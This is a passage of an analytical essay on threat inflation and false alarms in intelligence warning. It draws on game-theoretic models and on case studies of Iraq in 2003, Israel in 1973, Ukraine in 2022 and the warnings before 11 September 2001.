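An office that passes reports up the chain can err by staying silent before an attack or by warning when none is coming. The usual explanation of threat inflation is that the first error hurts the office far more than the second. After an attack, investigators look for whoever had the information and said nothing, as they did with the reports of summer 2001. A false alarm draws much less blame. Mueller observes that people still ridicule H. G. Wells for predicting that the war of 1914 would end war, but not for announcing, as the Second World War ended, that "everything we call life" would soon be over. People whose predictions of disaster fail can also say that their warnings prevented the disaster.

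The next premise is that the office weighs its own costs instead of the principal's. Let B be the blame for a silent miss and F the embarrassment of a false alarm. The office does better by warning whenever p × B is greater than (1 − p) × F, or

p > F / (F + B)

If the blame for missing a threat is 1,000 times the embarrassment of a false alarm, the office will report any threat with a chance above about 0.1%, although the principal may have no use for warnings of threats with a chance below 1%.

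An office that passes on too much need not exaggerate, because it could forward a weak report and honestly mark it as minor. But if senior people have time to read only reports with a high grade, they won't read that one, and a report that nobody read because it was marked minor is a poor defence at an inquiry. The office therefore has a reason to raise the grade as well.

Officials can also avoid blame by warning of everything at once. A founding document of the Department of Homeland Security declared that terrorists could strike anywhere, at any time and with almost any weapon, a warning so broad that no attack could prove it wrong. The New Republic's *Overblown*, a review of Mueller's book of that name, reports his view that political incentives lead officials to exaggerate so that nobody can criticise them later. Mueller's evidence consists of examples like the department's document,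 which fit the incentive argument but do not show how often offices behave this way.

### How a grading scale wears out

Suppose that five offices send a principal 20 reports each, graded from 1 to 5. In every office, one report deserves a 5, two deserve a 4, three a 3, six a 2 and eight a 1. The principal is considering a precaution that costs 15% of the loss it would prevent, and so takes it only for a grade whose reports have at least a 15% chance of being right. Then every office raises all its reports by one grade, except those already at the top:

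| Grade | Honest reports | Chance of attack | Reports after the rise | Chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 20% | 15 | 10% |
| 4 | 10 | 5% | 15 | 1% |
| 3 | 15 | 1% | 30 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 30 | 0.2% | 40 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 40 | 0.1% | 0 | none sent |

At the lower grades, the rise does no lasting damage, because a principal who hears about it can subtract one from each grade. But there is no grade above 5, so the 20% reports and the 5% reports now carry the same label, and the principal cannot tell them apart. On average they have a 10% chance of being right, which is too low to justify the precaution, so the principal does not take it even for the five reports that did justify it. A principal who has not heard about the rise does worse still, taking the precaution 15 times to prevent 1.5 attacks on average. If the offices raised their grades three more times, all 100 reports would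 have a 5, and the principal could not use the grades to tell any of them apart.

Grades start to rise because the first office to inflate benefits. If only one office raises its grades, the top grade contains seven reports with an average chance of 15.7%, and the principal still acts on all of them, including two that do not warrant action. When a second office does the same, the average falls to 13.3% and the principal stops acting. An office that mainly wants to avoid blame will still inflate, because its own 5% reports now look less serious than 5% reports from an office that has already inflated.

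Once all five offices are inflating, none gains by stopping alone. If one goes back to honest grades, the average for the top grade rises only to 10.8%, and the principal still does nothing. The honest office's two 5% reports now get a 4, along with twelve weaker ones from the other offices, so the principal takes them for 1.6% reports. If an attack follows one of them, the office will have to explain why it gave a 4 to evidence that every other office would have given a 5. Four of the five offices would have to stop together before the principal acted on the top grade again.

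This holds only if the principal cannot tell the offices apart or does not try to. A principal who kept a separate record for each office would see that a 5 from the honest office meant 20%, and would act on it.

### Reasons to hold back

Analysts do lose something when they raise a false alarm, because colleagues and principals remember it. This loss, F, is larger for a named analyst who briefs the same person every week than for an office whose report is one of many. Inflation should therefore be worst where reports are anonymous and plentiful.

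The official who receives the warning has a stronger reason for restraint. In an essay for The Cipher Brief, a former Defense Intelligence Agency officer argues that someone who acts on a false warning visibly and personally loses political capital, damages relationships or gains a reputation for crying wolf, while the consequences of failing to act on a true one are spread across predecessors, colleagues and the institution. The essay's main example is Ukraine. American intelligence correctly warned of the Russian invasion of February 2022, but governments imposed the most consequential sanctions only after it had begun. This is one practitioner's judgement, and governments may have had other reasons to wait, such as keeping the sanctions as a threat.

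If both accounts are right, the risk of blame gives warners a reason to speak up and officials a reason to wait. Woocher finds a similar split for psychological reasons, since officials tend to prefer the risk of a large loss later to a certain small one now. Warners who expect officials to wait have a reason to overstate the threat, and officials who expect overstatement have even more reason to wait.

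Trying to correct an inflated threat can also damage an analyst's career. A commentary by the Carnegie Endowment (2005) describes two CIA analysts who lost their positions for "causing waves" after they questioned the reliability of "Curveball", the defector behind the false claim that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories. One of them had been in Iraq in the summer and autumn of 2003 and reported serious doubts about his story. This happened after the invasion, so it can't explain the prewar claims, but analysts who saw what happened to these two would hesitate to correct an overstatement.

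### When an agency gains by misstating a threat

*Warning Against Recurring Risks* (Alizamir, de Véricourt and Wang, 2020) presents a mathematical model of an agency that must warn repeatedly. The agency privately receives early information about each possible disaster and sends a message to a listener, who decides whether to take precautions. Its reputation is the listener's belief about how accurate its information is. The agency wants the listener to respond properly to the current threat, but also wants to keep enough reputation to get a response to later ones.

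The model is a Bayesian persuasion game, in which the sender settles in advance on a rule for turning information into messages, and the listener knows the rule and interprets each message by Bayes' theorem. Exaggeration can still work on such a listener. In the example above, the first office to inflate got the principal to act on its 5% reports by mixing them with 20% reports. This would have worked even if the principal had known exactly how the office mixed them, because the average stayed above 15%.

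Alizamir and colleagues find that the agency's best policy depends on its reputation. An agency with a high reputation sometimes exaggerates threats, and does so more as its reputation gets worse. An agency with a moderate reputation discloses everything it knows. An agency with a low reputation plays threats down, and does so more as its reputation improves. If an agency's reputation fell steadily, it would therefore exaggerate increasingly, then become candid, and then abruptly start to understate threats.

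Under the blame argument, an office that fears blame for silence should overstate whether or not anyone trusts it. In the model, by contrast, the agency distorts its message to keep its influence over later decisions. A principal could correct for simple inflation by subtracting a fixed amount from every warning, but in the model that would be the wrong correction for an agency that nobody trusts.

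The World Health Organization, which can't compel its member states to act, inspired the model. Critics accused it of exaggerating the H1N1 outbreak of 2009, playing down Ebola in 2014 and delaying its alarm over COVID-19. De Véricourt, in *Warning against a pandemic*, suggests that such distortions might serve the organisation's long-run effectiveness, but acknowledges that it may simply have misread limited information. He says only robust statistical studies could confirm or refute the model.

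### Leaders who want a war

Political leaders can have a more direct motive for overstating threats than fear of blame. Freedman (2004), in *War in Iraq*, describes a long tradition of overstatement by those preparing the public for sacrifice. Danger can also raise a leader's approval. Mueller notes that in September 2001 George W. Bush received the largest rise in approval of any president, and that Jimmy Carter's low ratings soared when Iran seized American hostages in 1979. He does not doubt that Bush's concern about terrorism was genuine. Critics later alleged that officials also used colour-coded alerts for political ends.

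The main case in the academic literature is the American campaign for war with Iraq in 2002 and 2003. Kaufmann asks why the "marketplace of ideas", the open debate that is supposed to weed out bad arguments in a democracy, did not stop the campaign. He identifies four claims in the campaign: that Saddam Hussein could not be deterred, that he was working with al-Qaeda, that he was close to having nuclear weapons, and that he already had chemical and biological ones.

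Kaufmann argues that the administration won support for war partly by changing the question. Before 2002, the debate was about whether the United States could stop Iraq from attacking its neighbours, and most experts thought it could. The administration asked instead whether Saddam Hussein would attack Americans. Once that was the question, people who had been content with containment could support a war. Kaufmann takes the idea from the political scientist William Riker, who showed how a faction that keeps losing on one issue can win by shifting the debate to another.

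Control of secret information also helped the administration overstate the threat. Shortly before Congress voted on the war in October 2002, the administration released part of an intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons but withheld forty caveats and dissents. In one dissent, the State Department's intelligence bureau concluded that the aluminium tubes Iraq was trying to buy were not for nuclear use. The public did not see the dissents until July 2003, so critics could not quote them before the war. The press also gave critics little coverage. In a study of two weeks of television news before the war, more than half of the 393 people quoted were American officials, and only 4% were Americans expressing doubt.

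Support for an invasion rose from about 50% in August 2002 to 66% in March 2003. Kaufmann cannot show how much of this rise the campaign caused, and he acknowledges that the shock of September 2001 had probably made people less sceptical. The Thrall and Cramer volume compares four kinds of explanation: realism (states insure against the worst), domestic politics, psychology, and constructivism (shared ideas shape who is seen as dangerous). Its contributors did not fully agree on why the inflation worked.

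Scholars also dispute who did the inflating. Kaufmann writes that the errors did not come from mistakes by the intelligence agencies, and describes officials pressing analysts for useful conclusions. The presidential commission that reported in 2005 found no evidence that politics had distorted the intelligence, though the Carnegie Endowment points out that the commission's report tells the story of the two analysts just after that finding. Kaufmann probably lets the agencies off too lightly, given how far Curveball's story spread. But an error inside the agencies would not explain why the administration withheld the agencies' doubts.

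### Judging a threat without hindsight

People can easily call a threat inflated once they know it came to nothing. Woocher cites experiments showing that people looking back overestimate what they knew at the time, and that those who investigate intelligence failures tend to judge events more foreseeable than they were. Mueller invites this objection when he writes that exaggeration in the Cold War "seems clear in hindsight". His examples include a 1960 CIA projection that the Soviet economy might be three times the size of the American one by 2000.

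A list of fears that did not come true proves little about exaggeration, because an honest warning of a 10% chance will usually end up on it. Such a list also leaves out the threats that people took too lightly, and Mueller concedes in PRIO's *The Dangers of Alarmism* that Hitler was one. His better examples are people who claimed certainty, such as the novelist C. P. Snow, who said in 1961 that some nuclear weapons were certain to go off within ten years unless governments restricted them.

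Judging a claim only by the evidence available when it was made answers the objection. Much of the case for threat inflation on Iraq meets this standard. In September 2002, Cheney called credible a story that one of the September 2001 hijackers had met an Iraqi intelligence officer in Prague, although the FBI and the CIA had already rejected it. The story rested on a single informant. An intelligence estimate the following month judged Saddam Hussein unlikely to launch an unprovoked attack on the United States with weapons of mass destruction. By early March 2003, before the invasion, international inspectors had reported "no evidence or plausible indication" that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme.

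The charge of threat inflation is weaker for chemical and biological weapons, which are much easier to hide. Kaufmann accepts that before the war many experts thought Iraq might have active programmes, and that nobody could rule them out. Claiming to know that Iraq had such weapons inflated the threat, whereas a warning that it probably had them would have been wrong but not inflated.

Searches after the invasion of Iraq found no weapons of mass destruction, which gave the American public an unusually clear false alarm to learn from. In a July 2003 poll, 50% said they would be less likely to accept such claims from President Bush in future, and 45% said they would be just as likely. In early 2004, however, 57% still believed that Iraq had possessed the weapons. People who don't know that a warning was false have no reason to discount the next one, so a leader who inflates a threat may lose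 less credibility than he or she should.

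## Attacks that a warning prevents, and alarms that an adversary provokes

A tornado warning has no effect on the tornado, so by the end of the day anyone can tell whether it was correct. But an enemy planning an attack can see how the defenders respond to a warning and change the plan. He may call the attack off, postpone it or strike somewhere else, and the warning then looks false. He may also stage preparations for an attack he does not intend to make, so that the defenders raise the alarm for nothing. Either way, the intelligence service's false alarm ratio rises even though its analysts read the evidence correctly.

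### What a quiet period shows

Suppose that a warning has a 20% chance of being right, meaning that the enemy will attack unless the defenders respond. They respond, and nothing happens. If a response never puts the enemy off, the quiet shows that no attack was coming. If a response always puts him off, the quiet shows nothing, and the chance that he had planned an attack is still 20%. For the cases in between, let d be the chance that a response makes an enemy abandon an attack he had planned:

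P(attack planned | response, then quiet) = 0.2d / (0.2d + 0.8)

The result is 11% if d is 50%, and 18% if d is 90%.

This also changes what a principal should learn from a long record. In the earlier example, ten false alarms in a row lowered the chance that a source was good from 50% to 12%, assuming that the principal's response made no difference to the enemy. If the response would have deterred the enemy nine times out of ten, the same ten warnings without an attack lower the chance only to 45%. A principal who has been acting on intelligence warnings should therefore discount them much more slowly than tornado warnings, but warnings that nobody acted on are as easy to judge as forecasts.

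A service can excuse any record by arguing that its warnings prevented attacks. A commentary in War on the Rocks defends holiday terrorism alerts this way, suggesting that the money was well spent if the vigilance of police and intelligence agencies made an attack less likely. But the holiday would also have passed quietly if nobody had planned an attack.

When no attack follows a warning, evidence about the plan itself can settle whether the threat was real. In 2004 the American government publicly warned a handful of financial institutions in New York, Washington and Newark of a possible bombing. OODA Loop quotes Vince Cannistraro, a former CIA counterintelligence chief, who thought there was a good chance the attack would not happen because the warning rested on captured material that was now public. Even without an attack, that material shows that somebody took an interest in the buildings.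 Such evidence is often secret or missing. CTC Sentinel (2024) observes that people who work in counterterrorism can disrupt scores of attacks without getting much public credit.

An attacker may also move to another target. Richter (2025) reports on University at Buffalo research into how attackers adapt when they learn about new security measures at places such as airports and military bases. Announcing the measures can help attackers identify which places are defended, and how. If they strike elsewhere, no attack occurs at the place that received the warning, and anyone who tracks only that place will count the warning as a false alarm.

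### A game between a defender and a terrorist

Bakshi and Pinker (2018), in *Public Warnings in Counterterrorism Operations*, model the problem as a game between a defender, who decides when to warn the public, and a terrorist, who decides when to attack. The game is dynamic, meaning that what happens in one period affects the next, and zero-sum, meaning that the terrorist gains whatever the defender loses.

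When the defender issues a warning, people take care, and the terrorist may put off the attack. The public sees only that no attack came, assumes the warning was a false alarm, and responds less to the next one. A warning that works therefore damages trust as much as a mistaken one. Bakshi and Pinker find that the prospect of losing trust leads either to prolonged warnings or to more attacks at lower warning levels.

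A much simpler version with invented numbers helps explain both outcomes. Suppose that an attack does 100 units of harm to a public that is off its guard and 40 to one that is fully alert, and that each week of warning itself does 2 units of harm. A terrorist who is able to wait will do so until the warning ends. If the defender ends it, an attack will do 100 units of harm. The public will also have seen another apparent false alarm and may respond only half as well next time, so the next warning would limit the harm to 70 units instead of 40. Extending the warning by a week looks better to the defender, and it looks just as good the week after, so the warning continues. A defender who is more worried about losing the public's trust may instead save warnings for the strongest evidence, but the terrorist can then attack while people are less alert.

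Neither outcome in Bakshi and Pinker's game requires incompetence or political gamesmanship, so a long alert is not in itself a sign of threat inflation. In the same game, a terrorist who is readier to attack may attack less often, and a rise in the cost of warnings may make them more frequent. When each side adjusts to the other, the number of attacks or warnings is a poor guide to the size of the threat.

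The model assumes that the public misreads quiet periods and responds less as a result. The tornado studies differ on how strong this cry-wolf effect is. If the effect is weak, a defender can end a warning without losing much.

Bakshi and Pinker recommend that governments make decisions about warnings and security deployments independently. Pinker's earlier paper, *An Analysis of Short-Term Responses to Threats of Terrorism* (2007), compared the two. Warnings are relatively cheap but suffer from false alarms, while trained guards can stop an attack directly but are expensive and have to be in the right place. A government that quietly sends guards to a railway station spends money without reducing the public's trust, but the guards cannot deter a terrorist who does not know about them.

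### When the adversary wants a false alarm

Kolb and Conitzer (2020), in *Crying about a strategic wolf*, study an adversary who can discredit a source of warnings by delaying an attack. In each period, an expert receives an unreliable private signal about whether an attack is feasible and decides what to tell a decision-maker. The expert wants the decision-maker to act now but also to believe later warnings. Delays make the expert look wrong, but they also reduce the temptation to exaggerate, because exaggeration would add to the false alarms. Kolb and Conitzer show that this restraint can outweigh the credibility lost through delays, so that both the expert and the decision-maker gain from facing an adversary who reacts. Sometimes both also gain from the expert's ability to exaggerate, which can lead to more defensive action and more delay.

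An adversary can also create false alarms on purpose by holding exercises that look like preparations for war. Suppose that he masses his forces r times as a feint for every time he attacks, and that the defenders cannot tell the difference. The chance that any one massing of forces is real is then 1/(r + 1). Under the cost-loss rule, the defenders should stop responding only when this chance falls below C/L, which happens when

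r > L/C − 1

The adversary needs more than 19 feints for each attack if the loss is 20 times the cost of protection, and more than 99 if it is 100 times the cost. Repeated exercises are therefore a slow and expensive way to condition defenders who follow the rule. They work much faster on people who get used to the sight of troops, or who answer alarms only as often as they expect them to be true, as most of the students did in the cockpit alarm experiment.

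Threatening messages cost far less than exercises. In *Terrorist Feint*, Gartenstein-Ross and Panehal discuss threats that led officials in New York and Baltimore to raise their cities' alert levels. They argue that repeated bogus alerts will erode vigilance in the long term, but decline to second-guess officials without knowing what information the officials had. In the summer of 2001, some American officials suspected that al-Qaeda's threats were a deception.

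### The scares before October 1973

People often use the cry-wolf effect to explain how Egypt and Syria surprised Israel on 6 October 1973. In this account, Israel had mobilised at great expense against earlier Egyptian preparations that came to nothing, so its leaders did not believe the alarm when the preparations were real. The account has some basis, since Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had twice proclaimed a "year of the decision" and then done nothing, as Cohen and Davis point out in *Excessive Reliance on Deterrence Theory*. But it matters a great deal who gave the warnings and who doubted them.

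Israel State Archives' *December 1972* draws on minutes of meetings from one of the earlier scares. In November 1972, sources of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, reported that Sadat had ordered his army to open fire at the Suez Canal at the end of December and then prepare for a bigger operation. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, told Prime Minister Golda Meir on 1 December that the chance of Egypt trying to cross the canal was "close to zero". The chief of staff, David Elazar, accepted the estimate but wanted to prepare anyway, because Sadat sometimes did illogical things. Zvi Zamir, the head of the Mossad, was more doubtful. Two days later Meir told her government, "It isn't logical, it shouldn't happen, but it might."

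In the following weeks, news arrived that Sadat had dropped the plan for the moment. Like the warnings the Dutch received in 1940, the reports had apparently been right about the enemy's intentions, but anyone judging by results would have thought Zeira more reliable.

In the spring of 1973, new reports indicated that Egypt would attack in mid-May. Combat aircraft from Libya and Iraq had arrived in Egypt. Elazar and the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, began preparing the army in an alert known as Blue-White, and Israel called up some of its reserves. But Zeira again judged war unlikely, and no attack came.

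Military intelligence, whose main job was to warn of war, raised no false alarm in May. Zeira played down the danger, and the leaders prepared for war despite his estimate. No war came, so he looked right, and the leaders had a reason to trust him more in October, when he again told them that war was unlikely. In a cry-wolf effect, they would have distrusted the service because it had raised false alarms.

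How much credit Zeira deserved depends on whether the preparations deterred Egypt. Suppose a principal trusts two advisers equally. In each of three scares, one adviser, the sceptic, puts the chance of attack at 1% and the other puts it at 30%. No attack follows. If the principal's response could not have deterred the enemy, these three outcomes raise the chance that the sceptic is right from 50% to 74%. If mobilising would have deterred the enemy nine times out of ten, they raise it only to 52%.

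*The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013) argues that there was no imminent attack to put off. It compares the usual story with Egyptian memoirs and the minutes of Israeli government and general staff meetings. It argues that Israel's government, generals and intelligence officers did not think war was imminent in May, and that their measures were meant for the medium and long term. The army called up reserves for the Independence Day parade in Jerusalem.

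Cohen and Davis write that Israel had mobilised "at considerable expense" when Egypt bluffed. If the 2013 article is right, Israel spent that money in May on a parade, so the expense does little to explain any reluctance to mobilise in October. The article also implies that military intelligence raised no false alarm in May. Minutes written at the time are better evidence than memories from after the war, when many of those involved had reputations to defend.

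### The Egyptian exercise in October

In early October, Egypt massed troops along the canal in what looked like a large exercise. Israeli naval intelligence had concluded from changes in the Egyptian navy that it was preparing for war. Intelligence officers in Israel's Northern Command reached the same conclusion about the Syrian army, but neither assessment reached the leaders of military intelligence. A CIA bulletin on the day of the attack, which Cohen and Davis quote, described the Egyptian mobilisation as "more realistic" than in any earlier exercise, but still said that starting a war made little sense for Sadat. Familiarity with exercises probably made the build-up less alarming, but even analysts who noticed that this one was different could explain the difference away.

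*Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War*, published by the Israeli research institute INSS, describes how Elazar put the regular army on high alert on 5 October and reinforced the front lines, although Zeira thought war extremely unlikely. Elazar's deputy, Israel Tal, wanted to call up reserves as well. Tal was in effect applying the cost-loss rule when he argued, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *The Yom Kippur War*, that an unnecessary call-up would waste money and spoil the reservists' holiday, but failing to call them up before a war would be a disaster.

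Overnight, Zamir sent word from Ashraf Marwan, a highly placed Egyptian source, that Egypt and Syria would attack that day. The telegram changed the Israeli estimate from "low probability" to near certainty, according to Israel State Archives' *The Yom Kippur War October 1973*, and the army began to call up its reserves. Meir met her advisers at 8:05 a.m. Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out* records that Elazar favoured an extensive call-up of reservists and Dayan a partial one. The attack began at 1:50 p.m.

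The leaders' reaction to Marwan's report is hard to reconcile with the cry-wolf account. Meir and her advisers acted within hours, even though the Mossad had also supplied the reports of November 1972, which no attack followed. If that false alarm had badly damaged the Mossad's credibility, they should have been slower to act. This is not decisive, because a report as detailed as Marwan's might have overcome a good deal of distrust.

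### A fixed belief about Egypt

Most accounts of the surprise blame what Israelis call "the concept". Brookings' *The fog of certainty* defines it as the belief that the Arab states would not start a war they could not win. Israeli military intelligence held a more specific version, in which Egypt would wait until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and Syria would not fight without Egypt. But Sadat had decided in 1972 to fight a limited war with the weapons he had. He thought that taking some territory and holding it for a few days would be enough to make the superpowers intervene and force negotiations.

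The concept, the belief that Egypt was not ready to fight, explains the surprise better than the record of false alarms does. There had been only a handful of scares, far fewer than the 19 or 99 feints that would justify ignoring the next one. But someone sure of the concept can dismiss even excellent evidence of attack preparations as an exercise. Each scare that passes will then seem to confirm the belief, so the earlier scares probably did contribute to the surprise.

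American analysts made much the same mistake, although the United States had not paid for a mobilisation. Cohen and Davis attribute the American mistake to the belief that Israel's military strength would deter Egypt. But the American estimate is only partly independent evidence, because the analysts relied heavily on Israeli reports. Henry Kissinger, who was Secretary of State by the time of the war, later said that Israel had acquired an interest in "belittling Arab threats" because it feared that the United States would use the danger of war to press it for concessions.

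Silence also reassured Zeira. Israel had hidden listening devices in Egypt that its leaders regarded as insurance against a surprise attack. Military intelligence switched them on for only a few hours shortly before the war, and they picked up nothing unusual. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, find that the Americans made a different mistake before Pearl Harbor. They misinterpreted the Japanese fleet's radio silence, which carried considerable information because a fleet that stops transmitting may be trying to hide.

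The concept can't explain everything. *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* argues that the aircraft from Libya and Iraq met the concept's condition for war as early as April 1973. The government then told the army to prepare for war at the end of the summer, almost exactly when it came, but nobody followed this directive in late September and early October. Military intelligence kept rating war unlikely until the last hours, so it seems to have held the belief after the facts no longer supported it.

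Israel's leaders also misjudged how much they stood to lose. INSS points out that Elazar and Dayan underestimated the risk that the regular army would struggle to hold the front until the reserves arrived. A leader who expects the regular army to hold has little reason to pay for a mobilisation, even if war is fairly likely. Ikani notes that mobilising might also have encouraged Egypt and Syria to prepare for war.

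### The American warnings before the invasion of Ukraine

Earlier mistakes did more obvious damage to the credibility of American warnings before Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The warnings were persistent, but the French and German governments remained unconvinced. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to make a difficult journey home overland. Ikani attributes much of the disbelief to the false American claims about Iraq almost twenty years earlier, and to the Americans' surprise when Kabul fell in August 2021. A French insider said that people considered American intelligence "prone to political manipulation".

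This looks like discounting, but it is less clear that the discounting was rational. Iraq gave reason to suspect threat inflation, but Kabul was a miss, which is poor evidence that a service raises too many alarms. Neither case was about Russia. The Biden administration knew about both and fully accepted the warnings, which described what followed "in extraordinary detail".

### Scoring a warning when nothing happened

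A principal who judges warnings by whether an attack followed will mark down the ones that prevented an attack. Ikani quotes McCarthy's (1994) observation that "most successful warnings appear to be false alarms", because they give leaders time to avert or deter the threat. Her typology grades analysis, communication and receptiveness separately on a five-step scale: complete failure, significant failure, moderate success or failure, near success and full success.

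For a full success, decision-makers must receive the warning in time to use it, be receptive to it, understand what they are being warned about, and recognise that they are responsible for considering a response. They don't have to act, and leaders who dismiss a warning after weighing its substance have still been receptive to it. A warning can be a full success even if the attack goes ahead, and Ikani counts the handling of the Ukraine warnings in Washington as a full success.

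Applied to the other cases, the typology gives roughly these grades:

| Case | Analysis | Communication | Receptiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, December 1972 | Moderate: low estimate, but Sadat did have a plan | Full success | Full success: leaders heard both views and prepared |
| Israel, May 1973 | Unknown: depends on what Egypt intended | Full success | Full success: leaders prepared despite a low estimate |
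| Israel, October 1973 | Significant failure: low estimate until the last hours | Significant failure: dissenting assessments did not reach the top | Moderate: leaders acted on Marwan's report, but late |
| Paris and Berlin, 2022 | Full success by the Americans | Full success | Significant failure |

A single label for each case would hide most of this. The table also shows where the typology is hard to apply. Reviewers can grade communication and receptiveness soon after the event, but they can't grade the analysis without knowing what the enemy was planning, and historians still disagree about what that was in May 1973.

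Until better evidence about the plan appears, reviewers can at least check the smaller claims behind a warning, such as whether aircraft arrived or units moved when the analysts said they would. They can also keep separate records for warnings that led to a response and warnings that did not. Only the second record shows how often an attack follows when nobody tries to prevent it. That record may still make a service look worse than it is, because principals are most likely to ignore the warnings with the weakest evidence.

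## Threat reporting before 11 September 2001

American leaders received dozens of warnings in the six months before 11 September 2001, when al-Qaeda, Osama bin Laden's Islamist network, hijacked four airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people. Israel's leaders had experienced only a handful of scares before October 1973. If repeated false alarms make leaders discount a danger, the effect should be visible in 2001. Two official investigations had access to classified records. The intelligence committees of Congress reported on their joint inquiry in December 2002, and the independent 9/11 Commission reported in 2004, after interviewing the President and reviewing his daily intelligence briefings.

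### Warnings from March to September

Before the summer of 2001, threat reports about al-Qaeda had already surged at the end of 1999, in the summer of 2000 and during Ramadan late that year, according to the 9/11 Commission's *Threats and Responses in 2001*. In December 1999 the Jordanians discovered a cell planning to attack tourist sites, and American border inspectors caught Ahmed Ressam bringing in explosives for an attack on Los Angeles airport. Cabinet members conferred constantly, the FBI mobilised its field offices across the country, and the millennium celebrations passed without an attack. Ten months later al-Qaeda bombed the destroyer USS Cole in Yemen, killing 17 sailors.

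Threat reports rose again in the spring of 2001. The fullest account is the 9/11 Commission's *The System Was Blinking Red*, which takes its title from a remark by George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence. At the end of March the intelligence agencies issued an advisory about a heightened threat from Sunni extremists. In April and May the CIA warned several times that Abu Zubaydah, a major figure in the millennium plots, would soon attack, perhaps in Israel, Saudi Arabia or India. On 24 May alone, officials dealt with reports of plots in Yemen and Italy and of a cell in Canada. That month Cofer Black, who ran the CIA's Counterterrorist Center, told Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, that the threat was at 7 on a scale of 1 to 10, compared with 8 at the millennium.

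Black gave that figure before the peak. The House and Senate Intelligence Committees' *Joint Inquiry into Intelligence Community Activities Before and After the Terrorist Attacks* (2002) found that between May and July the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, reported at least 33 messages suggesting a possibly imminent attack. On 22 June the CIA told its station chiefs of a possible suicide attack on an American target within days. By 28 June Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, had written to Rice that a major attack was likely in July. At the beginning of July, senior officials were briefed that a "spectacular" attack, designed to cause mass casualties, would come with little or no warning.

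The government responded mostly abroad. On 21 June Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East, raised the force protection level for its troops in six countries to Delta, the highest. The Fifth Fleet left port in Bahrain, the Marines halted an exercise in Jordan, and the State Department closed its embassy in Yemen. Twenty countries took part in operations to disrupt cells linked to al-Qaeda. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, told the congressional inquiry that his department issued nine warnings between January and September, five of them worldwide.

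The heads of counterterrorism at the FBI and the CIA had expected an attack on 4 July. The holiday passed quietly, and the Counterterrorism Security Group, an interagency committee that Clarke chaired, kept the alert in force. In mid-July, reports began to indicate that bin Laden had delayed his plans, perhaps by as much as two months, but had not abandoned them. On 27 July Clarke told Rice that the spike in reporting had stopped, but urged her to keep readiness high through August. On 3 August the intelligence agencies advised that the threat would probably continue indefinitely.

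During these months President Bush asked his briefers several times whether any of the threats pointed to the United States. The CIA answered on 6 August with an article titled "Bin Ladin Determined to Strike in US". It appeared in the President's Daily Brief, a secret morning summary that only six people received. It was the brief's 36th article of the year on bin Laden or al-Qaeda, and the first about a possible attack inside the country. The Commission found no sign that the President and his top advisers discussed that possibility again before 11 September.

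Some officials saw many more warnings than others. The President's brief contained more than 40 articles related to bin Laden between 20 January and 10 September, or about one every six days. Each brief had six to eight articles, so those related to bin Laden made up roughly 3% of the total. In June, the peak month, 18 of the 298 articles in a similar brief for a wider group of officials mentioned Islamic extremists. Clarke, who worked on terrorism all day, estimated that there were tens of thousands of warnings about al-Qaeda and other terrorists, and probably hundreds of thousands. If the number of warnings alone caused fatigue, Clarke should have suffered from it long before the President did.

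### Scoring the summer's warnings

Several of the June warnings gave dates for attacks. Nothing happened within a few days of 22 June, or in July, so these were false alarms by the definition used here. Some of the warnings may still have prevented attacks. Foreign governments detained several suspected terrorists, which perhaps saved two or three American embassies. A briefing article of 2 July also mentioned delays to the attacks, and heightened American security might have caused them.

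The 9/11 Commission could not say for certain whether the summer's reports had anything to do with the hijackings. Those received in June suggested attacks on embassies in the Persian Gulf. The report of a delay of up to two months fits the date of 11 September well, but CIA analysts who later reviewed the summer's reporting thought that it might have concerned a separate stream of events, such as al-Qaeda's plan to assassinate Ahmed Shah Massoud, an Afghan opposition leader.

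### Evidence that leaders had stopped listening

The most direct evidence of a cry-wolf effect concerns Attorney General John Ashcroft. Thomas Pickard, the acting FBI director, said that after two briefings on the threats, Ashcroft told him he did not want to hear about them any more. Pickard dated the remark to 12 July, eight days after the 4 July holiday had passed quietly. The 9/11 Commission's *Notes* add that Dale Watson, the FBI's head of counterterrorism, remembered Pickard complaining that Ashcroft did not want the briefings because "nothing ever happened".

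If Ashcroft said this, he was reacting to false alarms as the cry-wolf account predicts. He and the two other officials at the meeting denied that he said it. Watson was not there. The Commission, which heard that Pickard and Ashcroft did not have a good relationship, could not resolve the dispute.

Other officials wondered whether the threats were a deception. In July Stephen Hadley, Rice's deputy, told Tenet that Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defence, questioned the reporting and thought bin Laden might be trying to study American reactions. Tenet replied that he had already answered the Defense Department's questions and that the reporting was convincing. Wolfowitz had reason to ask, since a government that closes embassies and moves a fleet shows an enemy how it reacts. But the doubt seems to predate the false alarms of July. Clarke was already arguing on 25 June that the threats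 were too sophisticated to be merely a psychological operation, and on 30 June the wider group of officials received an article headed "Bin Ladin Threats Are Real".

The advisory of 3 August is weaker evidence. It gave no date, so it was hard to prove false, which would appeal to an agency whose dated warnings had just failed. It was also correct, and it suggested that al-Qaeda was waiting for gaps in security. The Commission does not describe anyone who became less vigilant because of it.

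Bush's memory of the August article is the best-known item in the case. He and Vice President Cheney met the commissioners in the Oval Office on 29 April 2004. In *Commission Meeting with the President and Vice President of the United States*, the Commission's executive director, Zelikow (2004), recorded that Bush called the article "historical in nature" and said it had only reminded him of a danger he had known about since taking office. Nobody taped the meeting. The Intercept (2022) reported that Zelikow's summary, which the government kept secret until November 2022, is the only known official record of it. Bush was also speaking almost three years after the event, to people who were deciding how much blame he deserved.

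The two CIA analysts who worked on the article meant to tell Bush that the danger of an attack in the United States was current and serious. The text is enough to explain Bush's reading, although someone who had read 35 articles about the same enemy might well miss the change of subject in the 36th. Most of the items in the article date from 1997 to 1999. The more recent ones were "patterns of suspicious activity" consistent with preparations for hijackings or other attacks, surveillance of federal buildings in New York, and a telephone call to an American embassy about a plot with explosives.

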